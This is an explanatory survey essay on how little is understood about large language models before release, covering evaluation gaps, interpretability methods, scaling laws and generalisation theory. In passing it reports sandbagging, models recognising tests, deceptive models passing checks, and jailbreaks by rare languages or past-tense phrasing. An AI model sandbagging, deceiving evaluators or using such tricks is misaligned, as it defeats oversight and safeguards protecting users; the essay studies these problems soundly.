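# The gap between what is understood about large AI models and how they behave in deployment

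## What is known about a model when it is released

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, many of which can now also handle images and sound or operate other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors, estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside these models, and no theory lets developers predict everything a new one will do. Companies decide to release them largely based on test results, and researchers have only recently begun to measure what those tests miss.

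### How a model gets its behaviour

Training starts with a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Developers filter it, remove duplicates and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights. They begin as random values, so the model's first output is gibberish.

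In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. The algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the weights hold a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge because both help predict the next token, though nobody put any of it there by hand.

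A model at this stage makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, since text on the internet often runs that way. Developers therefore adjust it in a stage called post-training. They train it on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct, and adjusts the model's weights to make similar outputs more likely. Many recent models have also learned through this kind of training to write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They select the released model partly for passing those tests, so a pass is somewhat weaker evidence about its other behavior.

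An engineer can find the instruction that makes an ordinary program reject a wrong password, but no single line of code makes a language model refuse to help with a burglary. Its developer can print out every weight, but the weights are unlabelled, and the model spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts, which researchers call superposition. The training objective does not reliably predict the model's behavior either. Developers want an accurate and helpful product, but pre-training rewards the likely next word, which only partly overlaps with that goal. Post-training reduces the difference but does not eliminate it. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data.

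### Models, systems and deployment

People usually use an AI model, which is a trained network, as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access, links to other applications, and software that processes inputs and outputs. A system may also have filters that block harmful requests or answers, standing instructions that the user never sees, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools that let the model act, such as by running code or filling in a web form. Systems that pursue a goal through many such actions with little supervision are called AI agents.

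The same model can behave quite differently in two systems. A bank's customer service assistant and a programmer's coding agent may both run on one model, but with different instructions, tools and users. Testing the model alone leaves these out, and testing one system only partly covers the other.

Deployment means the use of a model for real work. The users may be the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff, and use by staff is called internal deployment. Internal deployment often comes first. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have in-house systems more capable than anything on sale, and that outsiders know very little about how those companies use them. A model can therefore be doing consequential work before its reported release date. After release, developers collect feedback, fine-tune the model again, connect it to new databases and change the surrounding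 software, and each change makes the system in use somewhat different from the one that was tested.

### Explaining, predicting and counting

Saying that a company "understands" its model could mean several things, and a company may have one kind of understanding without the others. It could mean that the company can explain which computations inside the network caused an answer, well enough to say how the answer would change if somebody altered them. It could mean that the company can predict from the training data, the training objective and the network's design how the finished model will act, before anyone runs it. Or it could mean that the company has measured how often the model behaves in a certain way, which requires many trials and a way of counting but no explanation or theory.

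In medicine, doctors can know how often a treatment works without knowing why. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and for some seventy years doctors could prescribe it sensibly because they could observe that it eased pain and reduced fever, and how often. Only in 1971 did the pharmacologist John Vane show that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that take part in pain, fever and inflammation. Around 1980, American studies linked aspirin in children with influenza or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the liver and brain. Eight decades of use had been a fair guide for most patients but had not revealed the risk to this small group, and with no account of the mechanism, doctors had little reason to look there.

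A language model is harder to test than a tablet, because people can type anything into it and its developer may change it next month. If a developer puts 10,000 test requests to a model and sees no harmful answers, a rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3 divided by the number of requests, or 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still produce as many as 30,000 harmful answers daily. The bound also holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of the real ones, and a developer cannot know that before release.

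Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found large gaps in what researchers understood about AI models. Researchers often could not trace how a particular input led to a particular output. The available methods of interpretability, the study of what a model computes and why, relied on major simplifying assumptions and could mislead people who used them carelessly. Researchers also could not reliably predict from theory when a new ability would appear. For instance, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagreed about whether better forecasting methods could anticipate such jumps. There were many measurements of how often models behaved in particular ways, but nobody could use them to give a quantified assurance that a system would avoid a specific harmful behaviour, as mature safety-critical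 industries do.

How much the missing explanation matters depends on how different the next use is from those in which the model's behavior has already been measured. If the uses are alike, the measured frequencies may be enough, just as patients did well enough on aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. If they differ, a developer could use a causal explanation or a sound theory to judge whether the old figures still apply. Without either, the developer can only find out by measuring again.

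### The evaluation gap

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's abilities or conduct before release. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that results on these tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests can overstate a system's usefulness. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but a human still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In other cases, a good score has hidden a danger. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to three limits of testing.

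Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, such as a giveaway in the wording, so its score overstates its knowledge. The questions may also have been in the training data, so that the model repeats memorised answers. Most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination. Tests can also underestimate ability. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Measuring the most dangerous abilities directly may be unacceptable, because a full trial of whether a model can help to build a weapon would involve some of the work of building one.

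Even a sound benchmark's score may not predict how a model performs in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, agreeing with a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The result shows that standard benchmarks can miss the harm done by a change that many companies would regard as a matter of tone, though it does not measure the error rate of any product on sale, because the researchers produced the effect on purpose. Evidence closer to deployment comes from a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe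 or ambiguous responses.

Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail, because nobody can list all its uses. For example, researchers found that they could get past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people once did something instead of how to do it. Any tester could have tried this, which suggests that the space of untried requests is large. For the same reason, a red team that reports no problems has not shown that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues add that red-teaming results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

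More careful questions would help with benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, and trials in realistic settings would help with scores that don't carry over to deployment. Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to address, because testers can reduce their number but cannot know how many remain. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, therefore argues for evaluation throughout a system's life. In the meantime, companies and governments base release decisions partly on the tests they have. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the developers had not confirmed that the models would do so.

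### Why a risk may first appear after release

Better testing would have caught some of the problems that turn up in use. The past-tense trick, for example, worked before release as well as after, and the same input would have produced the same output in a laboratory. In such cases the fault is already in the trained model, but testers haven't run the right test or enough trials to hit on a rare failure.

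Other risks arise from the conditions in which a model is used. A model that answers single questions well may go wrong after several hours of work with a web browser, a memory and an impatient user. Bengio and colleagues report that even a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's entire task. Testing the model alone cannot reveal such a failure, because the pop-up, the memory or the user is part of the cause. A tester would have to recreate those conditions, and would first have to guess which of them matter.

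People and institutions adapt to a system once they have it, and this creates risks even if the model's answers stay the same as in testing. Users who find that a system is usually right may stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Organisations build on the same few models, so one fault reaches hospitals, banks and schools together. These harms take time to develop, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. No trial before release can show how people and institutions will adapt, though a developer might well foresee the general direction.

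Real cases often mix these origins. A patient's unusual phrasing may bring out a fault in the model and lead to an unsafe medical answer, which does harm because the patient no longer asks a doctor. Distinguishing the origins is still useful because they need different remedies. A larger test set, for example, will not get the patient to consult a doctor again.

### A count of risks by timing

The best-known attempt to count AI risks by when they occur is MIT's AI Risk Repository. Its compilers searched the literature for published lists and classifications of AI risks and extracted every category and subcategory, which gave 1,725 entries from 74 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,480 of the entries had enough detail for the team to code them by cause. The team placed 62% of these after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% either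 spanned both phases or gave no clear time. These totals include Version 4 of the database, which added nine frameworks and about 200 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

This count is of entries in published taxonomies, so if ten frameworks include "privacy risks", it may count ten times, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity, so the 62% reflects what the writers of frameworks have paid attention to. They warn that a heavy focus on deployment could distract from threats that arise during development. They also concede that a division into before and after deployment simplifies how companies work, since a model may go through many rounds of release, monitoring and retraining. The timing code records when a risk occurs, not when somebody could have found it,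 so a flaw that dates from training and an over-reliance that takes two years to develop both count as post-deployment.

Reported incidents are skewed further in the same direction. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, an earlier classification of such incidents, only 2% occurred before deployment and almost all the rest occurred after it. Some of that imbalance probably comes from reporting, because a fault that a company finds and fixes in its own laboratory seldom reaches a public database.

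## Why interpretability explains only part of a deployed model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing causal explanation of a model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, counts a method as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internal parts and intervenes on them to find out what causes what. The survey notes that many researchers assume this kind of understanding makes AI systems safer, an assumption it describes as largely untested.

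Explaining a model from the raw numbers inside it takes several steps. Each step replaces the model with something simpler and loses some detail, and these losses accumulate.

### Activations and superposition

While a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 activations per token at each of them, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 100 million. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation exactly and change any of them to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean.

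Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design in which every layer adds its results to a running total that passes up through the network. These additions come from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single token and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Because both add to the same total, researchers can separate what each one contributed.

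Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, the units inside a layer. In image models they found neurons for wheels and for cars, and could see how the car neuron drew on the wheel neurons. In language models this mostly failed, because most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition in its exact sense, that the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature, on this account, is a direction in the space of activations, and the activations at any moment are roughly a weighted sum of the features present:

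h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

Here h is the list of d activations, each φ is the direction of one feature, each α is the strength of that feature in the current text, and m is much larger than d. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.017, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. A model can therefore represent a great many features that interfere with one another slightly, and this interference does little harm if only a few features are present at once.

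Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons responded to unrelated concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers have also found representations that do not lie along straight directions, which a method that looks only for directions will miss or distort.

### Sparse autoencoders

To undo superposition, researchers train a second neural network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder, E, turns the activations h from one place in the model into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry should be zero. Its decoder, D, then tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

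L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. It penalizes the autoencoder for each feature it uses. Each entry in z is a candidate feature, and the decoder holds its direction. A person or another language model works out what the feature stands for by looking through the passages in which it was most active.

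In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reported that Anthropic, the company he heads, had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. The billion is an informed guess, and nobody has a way to count the concepts not yet found.

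The reconstruction is also never exact. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, writes the original activations as the sum of the autoencoder's features and an error term, ε. Anything the model computes with ε has no label. A larger λ gives fewer features per token but a larger error. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, so many newer autoencoders drop it and keep only the k largest entries for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

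The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the training run. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from two random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same in both runs. Common, clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary the most. This is a problem for safety work because behaviour that no tester has seen may well depend on rare features. One theoretical reason for the instability is that when feature directions overlap, several different sets of features can rebuild the same activations equally well. A small reconstruction error therefore does not prove that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

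Even a stable feature can fail to activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A developer who relied on one feature to detect a dangerous topic could miss cases in the same way, with no sign that anything was wrong.

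### Tracing a circuit

Features describe what a model represents at one point. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. They call a chain of these effects a circuit. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

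*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding these chains, which the researchers developed using an 18-layer language model. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It takes the input to an MLP and uses sparse features to predict the outputs of that MLP and of the MLPs in later layers. They then replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder to get a simplified "replacement model".

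To study a particular prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors by which each layer rescales its numbers. Both are set to their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The researchers also add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors. The effect of one feature on another is then close to simple addition, so they can calculate how much each feature contributed to the next and finally to one output token. The result is a network of features and arrows called an attribution graph. People still have to group and interpret the features by hand. They can check a suspected link by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes.

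The replacement model's faithfulness depends heavily on the corrections. The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the method on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which runs on the transcoder's output alone, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back in. The local model matches the original exactly on its prompt because it includes this error. For the full version of the 18-layer model, Barez and colleagues report that the most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts from a large text collection. Neither version explains the attention patterns, so a graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin given where its attention heads sent information, but not why they sent it there.

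Each graph also covers only one prompt and explains only one token. The Dallas graph does not show what the model does with other cities, or with the same question halfway through a long and confusing conversation. An answer of 500 tokens would need up to 500 graphs, and Barez and colleagues say that summarising a computation across many tokens remains difficult. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise many mechanistic studies for examining the prediction of one next token when people use these models to produce long texts. These graphs are even less able to explain the behaviour of an agent that works for hours.

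In 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. This estimate was rough and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether they were satisfied, so it does not mean that they could explain a quarter of what users ask. It also cannot be combined with the 50% above, which counts matching predictions whether or not a person understood them.

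Other limits are specific to deployment. A circuit describes one version of the weights, so if the developer later fine-tunes the model, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change even though the test scores stay the same. The circuit also leaves out the rest of the deployed system. Most of the methods need the weights and activations, which the companies with the most capable models don't share, so outsiders mostly study smaller open models without knowing whether the findings carry over.

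### Methods that turn activations into words

Several recent methods translate activations more directly, without tracing circuits. The oldest is the logit lens, from 2020. A model normally turns its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens partway through the computation. Barez and colleagues group a July 2026 method by Wes Gurnee and colleagues with the logit lens, because it also expresses internal states as probabilities over tokens. Anyone can read the output without searching through millions of features, but a token is a coarse label, and an internal state may not correspond to any particular word.

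Other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. They feed recorded activations to a model, usually a copy of the one under study, and fine-tune it to answer questions about them. They hope that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Some evidence supports this. A copy usually explains the activations better than a different model does. In other experiments, researchers inserted the activations for a concept into a model, and the model could sometimes report that something was there without being trained to do so.

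The negative results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use these methods as a safety check. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which automated investigators tried to predict how a model would behave if circumstances changed. Investigators with activation-reading tools did no better than those with only the transcript. Another study found that explainers could pass the standard tests for this kind of description without access to the model's internals. A fluent, plausible description may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave, and readers have no easy way to tell.

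### Why finding a mechanism does not ensure control

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by changing its features. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But a developer usually wants a much more precise change, such as stopping one behaviour in every circumstance without affecting anything else.

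An accurate explanation of a mechanism may not be enough to reliably change a model's behaviour, because the mechanism may be one of several that produce it. For example, researchers have identified a direction in activation space that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures may also produce refusals. When somebody disables one component, others sometimes compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Under superposition, unrelated features share parts of the model, so changing a part to affect one feature is likely to disturb others. An intervention that works on one model or task may also fail on the next, so each use needs its own test.

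Developers can also control a model without explaining it. Orgad and colleagues point to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods. A developer who only wants different behaviour will therefore often have a cheaper and better option than interpretability, although this does not make its explanations wrong.

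### The 53-point gap

People often make this argument by citing a 53-percentage-point gap. The abstract of *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between "internal representations and output correction". The number comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), where it measures something different.

Basu and colleagues tested whether language models could spot urgent problems in 400 short medical cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, to separate the hazards from the harmless cases using only the model's activations, and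 it scored 98.2%. The 53-point gap between those two percentages was measured before anyone tried to correct the model, as Konrad and colleagues explain in the body of their paper.

Subtracting the model's 45.1% from the probe's 98.2% also has no clear meaning, because the two figures are on different scales. The probe's figure is an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case. The model's figure is its sensitivity, the share of hazards it flagged. Much of the gap came from the scoring method, which searched each answer for set phrases such as "call your doctor", so a response that advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider could count as a miss. With a more careful search, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9% and the gap fell to 25 points.

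There is also some reason to doubt the probe's score. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would score about 83%. This one scored 96% at the lowest layer, where the network has done little more than look up the words. It may have learned partly from style and vocabulary. If so, its score is weak evidence for Basu and colleagues' claim that the model "knows" about the danger and fails to act.

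The correction experiments are more directly relevant to control. The team also used Steerling-8B in these experiments, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts so that people can inspect and change them. On Qwen, they tried to steer with features from a sparse autoencoder. They also computed the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it caught and for hazards it missed, then added that difference to its activations while it wrote its answer. They did this at layer 22, calling it activation patching, and at layer 23, calling it a truthfulness vector, so two of their four methods are nearly the same.

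| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at its strongest, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector at its strongest, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling result is probably the most damaging, because Steerling was designed to be easy to correct. Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. More than 99.9% of the concept activations were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that most of the model's computation bypasses these concepts.

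The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only 62,662 activations, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, at least ten times as many as is usual in autoencoders that fix the number of active features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the result would look the same if the intervention had failed for some other reason.

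The best method corrected 24% of the misses, even though the researchers tested it on the same cases they had used to compute the vector, which should have raised its score. But about half of the 79 misses would not have counted as misses under the more careful scoring. The comparison also leaves out new false alarms among the harmless cases, and a vector that only made the model more likely to raise an alarm could correct some misses too. The study is decent evidence that these techniques do not reliably correct errors in two small models, but it does not establish a 53-point shortfall, let alone a general law about language models.

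Basu and colleagues also suggest running a probe alongside the model to pass suspicious cases to a person. The probe's value would then depend on how often it is right, not on whether anyone can use it to steer the model.

### Whether release should depend on explanation

Amodei made the best-known case for urgency in interpretability research in 2025. He argued that developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour whose causes they cannot see. Tests of outward behaviour are especially weak at detecting deception, because a deceptive model may behave well when tested. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

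The target was ambitious even by Amodei's own estimate that interpretability would need five to ten years to reliably diagnose very advanced models. His main practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some of them making good use of interpretability tools, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives no indication that the target is close, and it still lists getting from explanation to dependable intervention as an open problem. Amodei thought the methods too immature for a law to specify, so he asked companies to disclose how they use them rather than proposing that governments make releases wait for interpretability.

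Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has argued since 2025 for a more pragmatic approach. He proposes that researchers start from a concrete safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method helps, without waiting for a complete account of the model. Orgad and colleagues similarly want the field to judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, and to compare each method with simple alternatives such as prompting.

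The usual reply is that useful work often grows out of research with no obvious use. Orgad and colleagues accept this and give an example: a 2021 study described MLPs as a kind of memory, recommended no action, and later helped others develop methods for editing what a model has stored. The researcher Leo Gao goes further and argues for pursuing a complete causal understanding even if that takes a great deal of resources. A pragmatic programme is also a poor guide to problems nobody has thought of, because its tasks stand in for known ones. Finding such problems was many people's original reason for looking inside models.

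Others doubt that a complete explanation is possible. A model may rely on concepts that people have no words for, so any description in ordinary language would be unfaithful. Sceptics can also cite a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor from an early home computer. They had perfect data on every transistor and found some whose removal stopped one video game but not others, yet they learned very little about how the chip worked. The experiment shows the risk of careless inference from interventions. But engineers do understand microprocessors, so it is stronger evidence against the methods than against the possibility of an explanation. Barez and colleagues regard the present limits as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Amodei argues that partial progress still helps because each advance lets researchers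 diagnose more problems.

Konrad and colleagues think that the release of a model should not depend on explaining how it works. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a surgeon's licence, without needing a theory of her brain. They want AI systems to face similar checks, and they would authorise each use separately because a model's abilities are so uneven. They cite an experiment in which consultants with AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it. Each use would need a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a way to withdraw permission. A strong safeguard in one area could not make up for a missing one in another.

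The most serious objection is that a model with hidden aims could recognise a test and pass every outward check. A surgeon's examiners can make assumptions about human motives that may not hold for a language model. Orgad and colleagues hold that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without interpretability. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but deny that it should therefore decide every release. They again cite the 53-point gap, which is weak evidence for their position. Their better argument is that current methods cannot fully explain any model, so a rule that required a full explanation would block every current model, including those whose output a person can easily check.

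Their own proposal would also block many uses of AI. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study of performance after release. Most of these devices would fail the proposal's monitoring requirement, even though medicine is one of the more carefully regulated fields in which companies use AI.

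## What theory predicts about a trained model

If developers could calculate how a model would behave from its training data and training method, they could do without an explanation of the finished network. Theory gives good forecasts of one quantity, the model's average error in predicting the next token, but it is much less help in predicting the behaviour that users see.

### Forecasting the loss

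Researchers call the penalty that training reduces the loss, and usually report its average over text the model has not seen. It falls along a smooth curve as they enlarge the model and its training data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here with simpler symbols:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents a and b from completed training runs.

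If a and b were both 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the second term, and ten times as much text would halve the third. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so halving both terms would take 100 times as much computation. A company can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. It can also work out how to divide its budget between a larger model and more text.

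These estimates are easy to get wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained several early models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the trouble with small models on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that even then, small errors compound as the forecast reaches further. Outsiders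 often cannot check published laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

Nobody has derived the scaling curve from first principles. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) states that no current framework can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and the design of the network. Scaling laws summarise observations without explaining them, like Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton, so a developer who extrapolates one is assuming that the curve continues.

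### Why a lower loss does not settle what a model can do

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict most of its behaviour. Suppose a task needs a 50-token answer and a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.90, and errors are independent, it will get 0.90⁵⁰ of its answers right, or about 0.5%. At 0.95 it will get about 8% right, and at 0.99 about 60%. A developer who tracked only correct answers would see almost none for a long time and then an apparently sudden new ability, although accuracy per token had risen smoothly.

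In this example, anyone who knows the model's accuracy per token on the task and the scoring rule can predict the jump. Neither can be calculated from the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text and can fall even if the model improves only on tokens unrelated to the task. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request may depend on the first few tokens of its answer, which barely affect the average. Real errors are also not independent, because one wrong step in a calculation tends to cause others.

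In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often performance on actual tasks follows a simple law. They looked for a close straight-line relationship between performance and a transformed version of the loss in 46 tasks from an earlier study, and found one for 18 (39%). For the other 28, as the loss fell, performance either got worse, jumped suddenly, rose and then dropped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

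The results also depended on experimental choices that should not matter. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean law in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer options. On a different task, the text used to measure the loss determined which of two training datasets seemed better.

The 39% covers only tasks that an earlier team happened to choose, and some of the irregularity comes from measurement, so it does not show what share of a model's abilities is predictable. One task appeared to have no trend only because the models tested were too similar in loss. Scoring partial success can also remove some sudden jumps, but not all. The study is good evidence that a developer has to check that a law holds for each task before relying on it. Its tasks were benchmarks, and a developer would have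 even less basis for predicting behaviour such as deception or flattery.

However, a 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This helps a developer choose between two designs, but not predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached. Developers also often change the data, then alter the model's behaviour again in post-training.

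### Guarantees and the distribution they assume

An older branch of theory tries to bound how often a trained model will be wrong. One of its simplest results holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

future error ≤ error on the training examples + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and H is the number of different models that training could have produced. For a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, H is 2 to the power of 112 billion. Bringing the last term down to 0.1, or ten percentage points, would take about 3.9 trillion independent examples. Researchers have tighter versions, but Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* still describes bounds of this kind as loose, though it credits them with helping to explain why networks generalise better when they have more data.

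A developer can avoid the enormous H by testing the finished model on fresh examples. The larger difficulty is that both methods assume the examples and the future inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The proofs rely on the average over a random sample approaching the average over the population it came from, so they don't apply to a different population.

If inputs in deployment come from a different distribution than the test inputs, the error rate can be higher by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. For example, if 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, the distance is at least 0.02. The earlier bound of 3 harmful answers in 10,000 requests then rises to at least about 2%, nearly 70 times as high. The actual rate may be much lower, but the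 theorem does not guarantee that.

Such shifts are common. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes models that read scans from one make of MRI machine and became less accurate on scans from another. A drone trained by trial and error beat a champion human pilot by half a second, but after a small change to the course, human champions easily outflew it. People can see that a course has moved or a hospital has bought a new scanner, but it is much harder to tell what counts as a new kind of input for a language model. Nguyen notes that nobody has a generally reliable way to tell. Releasing a model also changes its inputs, because people write differently once they learn what works.

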